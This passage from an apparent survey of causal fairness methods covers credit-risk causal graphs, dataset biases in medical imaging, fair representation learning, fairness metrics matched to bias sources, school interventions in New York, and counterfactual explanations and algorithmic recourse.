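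Disagreement about a single arrow can also lead two people to make different decisions. Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, simulated two loan officers with data on 1,000 German credit applicants. Only one officer's model has a direct arrow from gender to credit risk. Both officers judged the same 300 applicants and approved anyone with at least a 70% predicted chance of being a good risk.

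| | With the arrow | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women approved | 24.0% | 43.8% |
| Men approved | 83.3% | 60.8% |
| Chance of ranking a good risk above a bad one | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The officers disagreed about 65 applicants, or 21.7%. Neither model was much better than chance at telling good risks from bad, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one. Their predictions were also tightly clustered, so a small shift probably moved many applicants across the cut-off, and better models might disagree less.

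Álvarez treats the two models as worldviews and does not ask which is correct, arguing that bias is always relative to a worldview. That seems right about whether lenders *should* use gender, but less so about whether gender predicts repayment with the other variables held fixed. The estimated weight on the disputed arrow was 0.383, with a standard error of about 0.19, so these data barely distinguish it from zero. A larger dataset could narrow that disagreement but could not show whether any remaining association was causal.

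Leaving out an arrow is often riskier than including an unnecessary one. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) planted direct discrimination against women in simulated loan data, then measured how many decisions would flip if gender changed only along forbidden paths. With the correct graph, 43.0% flipped. When they omitted the direct arrow, the figure fell to 1.2%, and the audit missed the discrimination. Adding a false arrow raised the figure only slightly, to 44.5%.

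One proposal is for lenders to publish a causal graph before using a model and attach a digital fingerprint of the graph to every decision. This would stop a lender from choosing a convenient graph after a complaint, but the lender could still publish a convenient one at the start.

### Sensitivity analysis and bounds

An analyst who cannot rule out a hidden confounder can still ask how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. This is *sensitivity analysis*. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, apply it to a law-school model like Kusner and colleagues', which uses only the parts of students' scores that race does not explain. The method has four steps:

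1. Build the fair model on the assumption that no hidden factor links earlier grades and test scores.
2. Suppose that a hidden factor does link them, with correlation p, and refit the causal model.
3. Use the refitted model to work out each student's features under a different race, and measure how much the "fair" prediction changes.
4. Repeat for other values of p, and ask experts whether the values that cause serious unfairness are plausible.

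The data alone can't determine p, because different values fit equally well. On the law-school data, the fair models' unfairness rose as p moved away from zero but stayed below that of two ordinary models, one of which did not use race. Results were similar for a 2014 survey of British health service staff. The comparison somewhat favors the fair models, because Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary models' unfairness differently, by how far their predictions were from the fair model's.

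Their method considers only hidden links between features. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, also allow hidden factors that link the protected attribute to the mediators, the background variables or the outcome. The analyst sets a limit on the strength of the confounding, and the method returns lower and upper bounds for the direct, indirect and spurious effects. If the range for the direct effect stays above zero at every plausible strength, the finding of a direct effect holds. The analyst can also use the method to train a model whose worst-case effects stay within a chosen limit. But the analyst still has to decide which strengths are plausible, and the range may be too wide to be useful. The lender that required a qualification and a job is a similar case, because the range of 12 to 36 points shows that jobs matter but not exactly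 how much.

### Working with part of a graph

Other methods can be used when some arrows in the causal graph remain undecided. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) and *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (2024) use graphs of individual variables. The method in Chikahara's *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) needs only a graph of clusters of variables, such as "medical results" or "physical tests", which takes far fewer statistical tests to estimate.

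The requirement is that

P(Ŷ | do(A = a), do(D = d)) = P(Ŷ | do(A = a′), do(D = d))

for all values a and a′ of the protected attribute A, where Ŷ is the prediction and D stands for features that a decision-maker may legitimately use. If the graph is incomplete, several sets of variables might be the right ones to adjust for. Chikahara lists the candidates and trains the model to reduce the largest unfairness that any of them gives.

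For the original lender, adjusting for age alone gives an effect of 0.18, and adjusting for age and jobs gives 0.10. A model trained to bring the larger figure close to zero would be acceptable under either assumption about jobs. It would be less accurate, however, and if jobs are only background, the lender would have given up useful information unnecessarily. The method also assumes that there are no unobserved confounders, so it can handle arrows whose direction is unknown but not missing variables. Because it equalises averages, it is also open to Kusner and colleagues' objection that such rules can hide discrimination against individuals.

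### Limiting what a causal audit can claim

*Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to these uncertainties once a company or regulator acts on an audit. It argues that institutions should disclose the assumptions that matter, let others challenge them, accept "unresolved" as a legitimate finding, and match the strength of their claims and actions to the evidence. It also proposes a Causal Card, a form that would accompany an audit and record the graph or graphs behind it, what they leave out, how far the finding depends on them, and what the institution decided to do.

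Three causal discovery programs produced different graphs from American census data on income. One found a direct path from sex to salary and several indirect ones. Another found a direct path from sex but no path from race. The third left most of the arrows undecided and found a definite path to salary only from marital status. An auditor who used only the second program could truthfully report that it had found no path from race, and a manager might then repeat this as "race does not affect pay".

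The proposal is sensible, but Zanna and colleagues have not studied whether the cards change anyone's decisions, and they offer no general rule for deciding which graphs are plausible enough to count. They recognise that institutions may play up uncertainty to put off a remedy, but answer that uncertainty about a serious harm can justify precaution. This leaves much to whoever judges how serious the harm is.

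### Whether non-causal metrics assume less

Defenders of causal methods can reply that everyone depends on causal assumptions and that they at least write theirs down. A popular non-causal metric, *equalized odds*, requires a model to make each kind of mistake at the same rate in every group. Suppose two groups each contain 100 people who will reoffend, and the police will catch 80 in one group and 60 in the other. A model that predicts exactly who will be caught makes no mistakes according to the records, so it satisfies equalized odds. But it misses 20 reoffenders in one group and 40 in the other. Anyone who calls it fair is assuming that arrests reflect offences equally well in both groups.

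In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) looked for three such problems in 14 datasets that fairness researchers often use: outcomes that stand in for something else, people missing from the data, and other policies of the decision-maker that affect the outcome. For instance, a bank that charges one group higher interest may cause some of the defaults that make the group look risky. Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. In the census data, if up to 5% of people had wrong labels and up to 5% were missing, the true violation of equalized odds could be as large as the measure allows.

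That figure is a worst case, and knowledge of how the errors arose could reduce it. The reply is also weaker against demographic parity, which Fawkes and colleagues found to be the most robust of the metrics they tested. Demographic parity compares only the model's decisions across groups, so mislabelled outcomes do not affect it. Reporting that a lender approves 40% of one group and 60% of another requires few assumptions, unless the report also blames the lender for the gap.

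Problems with labels and missing people also affect causal audits. An analyst who splits a gap in recorded reoffending into paths must make assumptions about arrests as well as about the arrows in the graph. Still, a critic who sees an arrow from group to jobs can object to it and propose another graph. Someone who reads only a table of equal error rates may not notice that the rates depend on how the police make arrests.

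## Whether knowing the source of a bias tells which remedy works

A police force that overlooks some offences and a clinic that never sees some patients both leave gaps in their records, but the gaps need different remedies. Many researchers therefore want to know what caused a bias before they choose a remedy. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, argue this for medical imaging, where models learn to recognise disease from scans labelled with diagnoses. They hold that biases can look identical in the data but need different remedies, so no method of removing bias can suit every dataset.

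### One set of labels with three explanations

Suppose a hospital trains a model on scans of 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B. The labels show disease in 20% of group A and 10% of group B. At least three explanations fit:

- The difference is real, and members of group B get the disease half as often. The model should keep the difference.
- Clinicians miss half of B's cases, so 200 of the B patients are ill but only 100 have the right label. The hospital should relabel the scans.
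- Many ill members of B never reach the clinic. Of every 1,125 who ought to have a scan, 225 are ill (20%), but 125 of those don't arrive. The clinic sees the other 100 along with 900 healthy people, and labels them all correctly. The hospital should find the missing patients, or count each ill B patient 2.25 times in training to make up for them.

To see what the wrong remedy does, suppose that in both groups a shadow shows up on the scans of 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people, and that clinicians miss cases with and without a shadow equally often. The table gives the model's estimate of the chance that a patient in group B with a shadow is ill.

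| Explanation | Labels left alone | Scans relabelled | Ill B patients counted 2.25 times | Group ignored | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real difference | 31% | 31% | 50% | 41% | 31% |
| Missed cases | 25% | 50% | 43% | 38% | 50% |
| Missing patients | 31% | 31% | 50% | 41% | 50% |

Giving extra weight to ill patients in group B is the right remedy if such patients are missing from the data. If the difference between the groups is real, the extra weight makes the model overestimate B's risk, which could lead to needless biopsies. Ignoring the group is never the right remedy. Relabelling never does worse than leaving the labels alone, so a hospital that can afford it might reasonably relabel some scans before it knows the source of the bias.

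The correct answer in the last row also depends on where the hospital will use the model. For the B patients who arrive, 31% is right as long as the same people stay away, but it becomes too low when access improves.

The hospital can't tell from the labels which explanation is true, because 100 of the 1,000 B patients have a disease label under every explanation. The scans help somewhat, since 320 B patients have shadows if clinicians are missing cases and 260 otherwise. But the hospital can use this difference only if it already knows how common shadows are among ill and healthy members of B. The scans don't help distinguish a real difference from patients missing from the data, because both explanations produce the same scans and labels.

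New data would help distinguish the explanations. Experts could re-examine 100 randomly chosen B patients labelled healthy. They should find about 11 missed cases if clinicians have been overlooking half the ill patients in B, and none otherwise. If they find none, the hospital could test 200 random members of B who ought to have a scan, whether or not they came to the clinic. It should find about 40 ill people if patients are missing from the data and about 20 if the difference is real.

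### Three sources of dataset bias

Jones and colleagues generalise this kind of example with a causal graph. They divide a scan into features that the disease causes and features that reveal the patient's group. In a photograph of a skin lesion, for example, the lesion belongs to the disease features and the colour of the surrounding skin to the group features. An unbiased dataset has only three arrows:

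- disease → disease features
- disease → label
- group → group features

Group features then add nothing to a diagnosis:

P(label | disease features, group features) = P(label | disease features).

A single extra arrow from the group to the disease, the disease features or the label breaks this equality, and a model that fits the data well will then start to use the group features. Jones and colleagues name the resulting biases after what differs between the groups, and give a fair and an unfair medical example of each.

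| What differs | Extra arrow | Fair example | Unfair example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence (how common the disease is) | group → disease | Age raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, which a model predicts from brain scans | Racial groups have unequal access to the skin clinic that supplies the data |
| Presentation (how the disease looks) | group → disease features | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast density differs | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease than others |
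| Annotation (how people or programs label it) | group → label | Doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis from a CT scan | A language model labels X-rays from written reports, and handles English reports better than Spanish ones |

An arrow in this table can represent selection as well as an effect on health. In the clinic example, race need not cause skin disease, because the dataset contains only people who got to the clinic. The missing patients in group B are therefore an unfair prevalence disparity, and the missed cases are an annotation disparity.

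Jones and colleagues suggest separating the fair version of a bias from the unfair one by imagining the model used in a setting without the bias and asking whether the causal arrow would still be there. Age would still raise the risk of Alzheimer's disease, so a model that ignored it would do worse for no good reason, and giving the model the patient's age may even help. Unequal access to a clinic, however, ought to disappear. The fair and unfair versions of each bias look the same in the data, so telling them apart requires medical knowledge and often an ethicist.

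When the bias is fair, they recommend ordinary training. When it is unfair, the advice depends on the source:

- For prevalence, collect more data, rebalance the groups or train the model to ignore group features.
- For presentation, collect better data, because it is unclear whether any existing method works.
- For annotation, relabel the scans under one policy. A statistical correction would need strong assumptions about how the errors arose.

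For two of the three sources, then, a correct diagnosis mainly shows that the hospital needs better scans or labels. This could save the hospital from buying software that can't help, but it gives little help in choosing between algorithms. Real datasets may also contain several biases together, and Jones and colleagues knew of no method for images that could remove an unfair bias while keeping a fair one.

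*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) shows that the harm a bias does depends on how easily a model can detect a person's group, as well as on the bias's source. Jones and Glocker trained models to predict people's group from medical images. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions of sex scored 0.64 from photographs of the retina and up to 0.99 from chest X-rays.

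They then relabelled a random 25% of the ill people in one group as healthy, trained models to diagnose disease from the altered data, and tested them against the original labels. When the group was hard to detect (a score below 0.9), accuracy did not fall by a statistically significant amount. As detection got easier, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy.

The shadow example shows why. If clinicians miss cases, a model that can identify B patients learns their bad labels and estimates a 25% risk. A model that can't identify them blends the two groups' labels, and its estimate of 38% is closer to the truth. But blending also lowers the estimate for group A from the correct 50% to 38%. Jones and Glocker corrupted a smaller share of the labels, so neither group lost much where the group was hard to detect.

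### Removing group information

If a model misuses group features, an obvious remedy is to stop it from using them. A neural network turns a scan into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, and predicts from that list. *Fair representation learning* trains the network so that nobody could work out the person's group from the representation. Unlike deleting the group column from a loan file, this training also targets traces of the group elsewhere in the input.

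Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, set out to prove that this can't both change anything and cost nothing when the test data resemble the training data. They define two properties, writing I(a; b) for the amount that knowing a tells us about b:

- Removal is *effective* if the fair representation carries no information about the group in the training data but an ordinary one would: I(group; ordinary) > I(group; fair) = 0.
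- Removal is *harmless* if, in the test data, the fair representation is as informative about the label as the whole scan: I(label; fair) = I(label; scan).

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Assume that ordinary training keeps the features that help to predict the label and drops the rest.
2. If removal is effective, ordinary training must have kept some group features. They therefore helped to predict the training labels, even alongside the disease features.
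3. A fair representation can use only the disease features. If removal is harmless, the group features must add nothing to them in the test data.
4. If the training and test data have the same distribution, group features cannot both help and add nothing.

The first claim in step 3 is too strong. Suppose one hospital's scanner makes every image 10 units brighter, and its patients are otherwise like those elsewhere. A network could use a group feature to subtract 10 units from that hospital's images. The corrected brightness would then reveal nothing about which hospital an image came from, and the correction would remove no medically useful information.

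The practical conclusion survives, though, because there is a simpler argument for it. With enough data and a flexible enough network, ordinary training already gives the best possible predictions for data of that kind. Any method that changes those predictions makes them worse on average. (With too little data, as the team acknowledges, removal might help by keeping the network simpler.)

Removing group information therefore makes sense for someone who expects the group features to stop being useful after training, as they would if the hospital fixed its labels. Most published comparisons can't detect this benefit because researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets. Both sets then contain the same bias, so a model that reproduces it scores better.

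### Testing removal on altered datasets

Jones and colleagues tested this with two collections of chest X-rays, two of skin images and one of retinal photographs. Combining each collection with its available attributes (age, sex, race or skin type) gave 11 cases. They treated the original data as unbiased and made three altered versions of each case, in which they did one of the following to half of the ill people in one group:

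- blurred their scans, to create a presentation disparity
- dropped them from the dataset, to create a prevalence disparity
- labelled them healthy, to create an annotation disparity.

They trained 660 networks, some in the ordinary way and some with one of two removal methods, and tested them on unaltered data. In all 11 cases where the training data were also unaltered, removal reduced accuracy or left it about the same, as the theorem predicts.

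Removing group features helped only when the training scans were blurred and the group was easy to detect, and even then it helped only the group with the blurred scans. It brought little benefit when the team had dropped or mislabelled patients. When the group was hard to detect, removal made diagnosis substantially worse for both groups, perhaps because the network could not discard group features without also losing disease features. Averaged over the three biases, removal worked better the easier the group was to detect, with rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.56 in the two groups.

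These results count both for and against choosing a remedy by the source of the bias. The source clearly mattered, because the same method helped with one source and not with the others. But in *No Fair Lunch*, Jones and colleagues had listed removal as a remedy for unfair prevalence disparities and doubted that any existing method could fix presentation disparities. In the later experiments, removal did little for prevalence disparities and worked best for presentation disparities. A causal graph can show that a remedy is suitable in principle, but not that a network will learn the right thing.

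The experiments are also artificial. Blurring is a crude stand-in for a late referral, and the original datasets may have had their own biases. The team did not compare removal with relabelling or rebalancing, so the experiments test only part of the advice.

A remedy that works for one prediction may also fail when someone reuses the resulting representation for another. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) trained representations to be fair while predicting one outcome, then used them to predict others. On a health dataset, when the new outcome was largely unrelated to the original one, the gap between groups could be larger than with a representation trained without regard to fairness.

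### Matching a fairness measure to the bias

Knowing the source of a bias can also help an auditor choose a measure of fairness. No one can observe counterfactual fairness directly, but Anthis and Veitch (2023) show in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that it coincides with a different observable measure for each of three biases.

| Bias | Example | Matching measure |
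| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement error | Race affects whether police record a crime, but not whether someone commits it | Demographic parity: equal rates of positive predictions |
| Selection on the outcome | Illness and social class both affect who gets a laboratory test | Equalized odds: equal error rates |
| Selection on the features | Financial history and group both affect who deals with a bank | Calibration: among people with the same prediction, equal shares turn out to have the outcome |

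In their setting, a counterfactually fair model uses only features that group membership does not affect. With measurement error, nothing else connects those features to the group, so the model satisfies demographic parity, as in Rosenblatt and Witter's argument. With selection on the outcome, selection into the dataset links group to outcome, and the features are related to the group only through the outcome. Among people with the same outcome, the features are therefore unrelated to the group, which gives equal error rates. With selection on the features, group and outcome are related only through the features, so they are unrelated among people with the same prediction.

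The hospital example illustrates the first two matches with numbers. Suppose the hospital flags everyone with a shadow. Group membership could affect who has a shadow only by affecting who is ill, so this rule is counterfactually fair if the disease is equally common in both groups.

| | Missed cases | Missing patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged in group A | 32% | 32% |
| Flagged in group B | 32% | 26% |
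| Flagged among A patients labelled healthy | 20% | 20% |
| Flagged among B patients labelled healthy | 27% | 20% |

In every case, the rule flags 80% of the patients labeled ill. If clinicians miss cases, the rule satisfies demographic parity but seems to wrongly flag more healthy members of B, because some of those labeled healthy are actually ill. If patients are missing from the data, the error rates match across groups but demographic parity fails. An auditor who applied the wrong measure would tell the hospital to change a fair rule.

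If the disease really is less common in group B, none of the three matches applies. Anthis and Veitch assume that the association between group and outcome is "purely spurious", meaning that neither affects the other. That is plausible for some errors in police records, but much less plausible for loan repayment if discrimination at work makes it harder to repay. They also assume that the protected attribute shares no cause with the other variables.

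A further assumption is that no causal effects happen to cancel exactly. This is reasonable for a model that nobody has adjusted. But Anthis and Veitch also suggest enforcing the matching measure with standard software to achieve counterfactual fairness, and the software could meet that measure by making effects cancel. Silva's college, which scored applicants relative to their own group's average, had equal rates because effects canceled, yet it was not counterfactually fair. The matches therefore seem safer for checking a model than for training one.

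Anthis and Veitch tested their theory on American census records, adding an invented protected attribute and each of the three biases. To make a fair model, they trained an ordinary one with each person's group as an input, ran it twice for each person, once with each group, and averaged the predictions, weighted by group size. The matching gap was close to zero for each bias.

| Bias added | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
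| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement error | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.82 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Selection on the features | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Fairness appeared to reduce accuracy only when the models were tested on the biased data. With measurement error, the fair model was right 77.0% of the time on the biased records, compared with 82.8% for the ordinary model. On unbiased records, the fair model did better, with 82.0% against 80.3%. A model trained on unbiased records reached 86.7%, so the fair model recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the bad labels. With selection on the outcome, the fair model recovered all the lost accuracy, and selection on the features caused no loss.

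This confirms that the theory works when its assumptions hold. But the experimenters knew which bias they had introduced, and an auditor with real records would have to identify the bias first.

### Intervening on an institution

Sometimes a diagnosis identifies a cause that no change to a model can fix. Counting each ill B patient 2.25 times corrects the hospital's estimates, but it doesn't help anyone reach the clinic. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, argue that a fair prediction often comes too late, because people have already lost opportunities by the time anyone collects the data. They use causal models to decide where an institution should spend its money.

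In one of their examples, a city can subsidise one person's move to a neighbourhood with good transport. Over ten years, the move would add $100,000 to a minority resident's income and $150,000 to a majority resident's, because discrimination limits the minority resident's gain. A city that wants the largest increase in total income would subsidise the majority resident's move, which would widen the income gap.

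Kusner and colleagues therefore limit *privilege*, the amount by which someone does better than they would have done as a member of another group. The planner chooses a set of interventions z to maximise

Σ_i E[Y_i(z)],

within a budget and on the condition that, for every person i and every other group a′,

E[Y_i(a_i, z)] − E[Y_i(a′, z)] < τ.

Y_i is the outcome for person i, a_i is that person's actual group, and τ is the most privilege the planner allows. If τ is $50,000 or less, the city cannot choose the majority resident, so it gives the subsidy to the minority resident.

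They applied this to 345 New York high schools, imagining that the government would pay for calculus teachers at 25 of them to get more students to take college entrance exams. They classed each school by its largest racial group and assumed that students could take classes at nearby schools. With no limit on privilege, all 25 teachers went to mostly white schools. With a strict limit, the teachers went to mostly Black and mostly Hispanic schools, some of them in poor neighbourhoods.

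The benefit of a calculus class is an estimate from school records, since nobody hired teachers to test it. Schools that offer calculus may differ in other ways that lead more students to take the exams. The limit on privilege also requires an estimate of how a school would have done if its students had mostly been of another race, which again raises the objection that race cannot be changed while everything else stays the same.

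Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, avoid that question. They use race only to sort students into groups, then look for the schools where new teachers would most narrow the measured gap in exam-taking. They need only the causal effect of the new teachers. Because a planner could narrow the gap by making the better-off group do worse, their method can include a rule that no group may end up worse off.

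Bynum and colleagues tested an approach that reduces the gap between students on 490 New York schools, and compared it with one that limits privilege, the advantage that race gives a school. The two approaches can select completely different schools, even with the same data and the same intervention. A planner who knows that schools lack calculus teachers therefore still has to choose between these goals to decide which schools should get them. Bynum and colleagues add that their results are sensitive to how they built the causal models.

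### A trial in New York schools

An institution can also carry out a remedy and measure its effect. In New York, children choose from more than 900 high school programmes and rank their choices, and an algorithm gives each child one place. Earlier research found that Black, Hispanic and low-income students often did not apply to better programmes that were no further from home and would have accepted them. This suggests that part of the disparity arises when families choose where to apply, before the algorithm assigns places.

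Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, tested a remedy aimed at that stage. Working with the city's school system, they sent children personal lists of nearby, high-performing programmes where the child had at least a 99% predicted chance of a place. They chose middle schools that had sent few students to such programmes.

The predictions assumed that other children's applications would stay the same, but the lists were meant to change them. In simulations, recommending every suitable programme to every child filled some programmes and sharply lowered the chances of getting in. Children with the fewest good programmes nearby suffered most. The team therefore limited how many children would hear about each programme. A causal analysis that considered one child at a time would have missed this.

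In a randomised trial, 16.4% of the 444 children who received lists applied to a programme on their list. Among the 822 children who received none, 10.5% applied to a programme that the team would have recommended. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011). The evidence on places is weaker, with 5.6% of children with lists and 3.3% of those without getting a place at such a programme (p = 0.071). No programme rejected a child who had received a list recommending it. Children who applied to a recommended programme but did not end up there had got a place that they ranked higher.

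This is good evidence that the lists changed where children applied. But the trial compared lists with no lists, so it can't show whether a remedy based on a causal diagnosis works better than one chosen another way, such as changing the admission rules or sending everyone at a school the same list.

None of the other studies makes that comparison in a deployed system either. The medical imaging experiments used biases that the researchers had created, Anthis and Veitch created biases in census records, and the study of calculus teachers used only a model. The case for choosing a remedy by the cause of the bias therefore rests on theory and on simulations in which the researchers already knew the cause.

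A fair test in deployment is difficult because, as Jones and colleagues point out, judging the results requires unbiased data, and anyone who had such data could train a model on them and would not need a remedy. But judging a model takes far fewer cases than training one, so a test can be feasible even when there are too few unbiased data for training. Researchers could randomly assign hospitals either to diagnose the source of a bias before choosing a remedy or to apply a standard remedy. Independent doctors could then check a few hundred people for each hospital, including some who had never come to the clinic.

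## Counterfactual explanations with and without a causal model of the world

Institutions can try to remove the causes of a bias, but a person rejected by a model usually wants to know what to do next. A counterfactual explanation, such as "You would have got the loan if your income had been higher", may describe only the lender's model. Researchers disagree about how much it must also get right about the applicant's life.

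### Searching for the nearest approved file

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, think that giving a counterfactual explanation only requires knowing how the model's output depends on its inputs. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and explains that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. They define such an explanation as a statement that the model would have returned a different score if certain inputs had been different "and all other variables had remained constant".

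To find one, a computer searches for the altered file x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here f is the trained model, x is the person's real file and y′ is the desired output. The first term measures how far the altered file's score is from y′, and the second measures how much the altered file differs from the real one. The program raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to y′. It also starts the search from several random points, because a single search can get stuck on a poor solution. The different solutions can serve as alternative explanations.

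The result depends heavily on how we measure distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k,

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between people's values for input k and the median value. Dividing by it means that a change counts as large only if it is large compared with the usual differences between people. Adding absolute values instead of squares favours solutions that change only a few inputs, which are easier to explain.

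They tried this on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades. For one student with an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an entrance test score of 18.3, they searched for changes that would make the predicted grade average. With ordinary squared distances, the search produced a test score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. With the weighted distance, it raised the test score to 34.9 and didn't change the grade average.

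Wachter and colleagues give these explanations three purposes:

- **To understand a decision.** The applicant learns some of the facts that it depended on.
- **To contest it.** An applicant who hears that a low income was decisive can check whether the lender recorded the right income. Without that information, someone might have to look for errors in tens of thousands of records.
- **To act.** The applicant learns what to change before applying again.

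The first two purposes do not require a causal model of the applicant's life. Someone who trusts Capricorns more than people with other star signs would trust you more if you were a Capricorn, even though star signs don't make anyone trustworthy. Treating inputs as independent is also reasonable when looking for errors, since a typing mistake in the income field does not change the savings field. Wachter and colleagues add that accurate causal models are difficult to build and to explain to the public.

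They concede that the third purpose is harder. Changing one thing may change another, as when a new career also brings a higher income, so the explanation can be a poor guide to action. They suggest that a lender could promise by contract to approve anyone who makes the stated changes within a set time.

### Advice that allows for side effects

*Recourse* means the actions a person can take to get a better decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that advice about these actions must account for cause and effect in the person's life. In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $200,000, which is $25,000 short.

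If we treat the two inputs as independent, the applicant needs either $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in savings. But suppose that people save 30% of their salary, so that for this applicant

savings = 0.3 × salary + 2,500.

The 2,500 is 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000, calculated in the abduction step of the three-step counterfactual. Each extra dollar of salary now adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 to the total, so a $10,000 raise is enough.

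| Change | Salary | Savings | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| Higher savings | 75,000 | 30,000 | 225,000 |
| Higher salary, savings unchanged | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 |
| Higher salary, savings follow | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 |

An applicant who aimed for a salary of $100,000 would in fact reach a total of $262,500, far more than the lender requires.

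Ignoring side effects can also produce advice that fails. Suppose the better-paid job is in an expensive city, and taking it would reduce the applicant's savings by $5,000. With a salary of $100,000 and savings of $20,000, the total would still be $200,000.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search for an action instead of the nearest file. They choose the action A that minimises cost(A), their measure of effort, provided that the model approves the file that the causal model predicts after A. They prove that changing the inputs named in an ordinary counterfactual explanation generally produces the file it describes only if those inputs have no effect on any others. In the loan example, savings meet this condition but salary does not. Raising savings to $30,000 would therefore work, but by their measure it takes about twice as much effort as the $10,000 raise.

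The method was also tested on German credit records. For one 32-year-old man, the ordinary explanation amounted to waiting six years, while the causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less. Among 50 rejected applicants, the ordinary advice required on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. The causal method could not have required more effort than the ordinary advice, because it searches for the action that takes the least effort under the same assumed equations that the comparison uses. The figures therefore measure how much difference those equations make, and the advice was not tested on real applicants.

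Real actions often differ from interventions on a single variable. Someone who changes jobs for a higher salary also resets their length of employment, which the lender may consider too. Other inputs, such as a credit score, can change only as a result of something else the person does.

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, adds that advice should include what not to change. In a variant of the loan example, savings are 30% of salary plus an initial deposit. An applicant with a salary of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000, which is enough for approval. If the bank says only that the salary and deposit are sufficient, the applicant might spend 20,000 of the savings and be surprised by a refusal.

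Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely known, but reply that advice that treats inputs as independent also relies on a causal assumption, usually a false one. This seems right for advice, but it is not an objection to using counterfactual explanations for Wachter and colleagues' first two purposes. Karimi and colleagues still recommend ordinary counterfactual explanations for auditing models.

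### Flipping the prediction without changing the outcome

Even a correct causal model of how salary affects savings does not guarantee good advice, because an action can change a prediction without changing the actual outcome. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes *acceptance* (a better decision from the predictive model) from *improvement* (a better outcome in the world).

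Their example is a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. To add some invented numbers, suppose that 20% of unvaccinated visitors and 5% of vaccinated ones are infected. Of those infected, 80% have a cough, compared with 10% of the rest. An accurate model would then estimate these chances of infection:

| | Cough | No cough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unvaccinated | 67% | 5% |
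| Vaccinated | 30% | 1% |

If the hospital turns away anyone with an estimated risk above 50%, an unvaccinated visitor with a cough could get in by taking cough drops. The model's estimate would fall from 67% to 5%, but the visitor's real chance of being infected would still be 67%.

The hospital could make the model rely less on coughs, but it would then miss more infections. König and colleagues change the advice instead. They look for the cheapest action a for which

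γ(a) = P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), what we know about the person)

reaches a chosen level, such as 95%. Y = 1 is the good outcome, in this case not being infected. Cough drops do not affect Y, so the method never recommends them.

γ has two versions. The individual version uses everything in the person's file but needs a complete structural causal model. The group version needs only the causal graph and the assumption of no hidden confounders. It averages over people who share the features that the action cannot affect. For vaccination, the group might be everyone with the same postcode, but not everyone with a cough, because vaccination affects who gets a cough.

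The hospital also has to let the improved visitors in. Suppose it admits anyone whose predicted chance of being healthy is above t, and let η be the share it admits after the action. Those it admits score at most 1 and the others at most t, so the average score is at most η + (1 − η)t. If the average score equals γ, it follows that

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t).

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the hospital will admit at least 90% of the people who take the advice.

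König and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated datasets. In the three where people could game the model, ordinary counterfactual explanations and the earlier causal method led to almost no improvement. In one dataset, about programmers applying for a job, both methods always suggested polishing the applicant's profile on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience.

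That advice takes more effort to follow, and someone who needs a job soon may prefer the other methods' easier advice, but the easier advice was less reliable. When the team retrained the models on the same data, the new versions often rejected people who had followed it, while those who had really improved were nearly as likely to be accepted as before. Contracts like the one Wachter and colleagues suggest would protect applicants from such rejections, but would commit the employer to hiring people who can't do the job.

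The simulations assumed that the adviser knew the correct causal model, so they did not test how well the method works with a wrong one. König and colleagues also accept that gaming a model may be justified if the model's task is morally questionable.

### One word for two quantities

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use the word "counterfactual" for different things. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) defines a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue or unrealised. People who estimate causal effects choose the "if" part and want to know the "then" part, while people who explain models choose the "then" part, such as approval, and look for an "if" part that would produce it.

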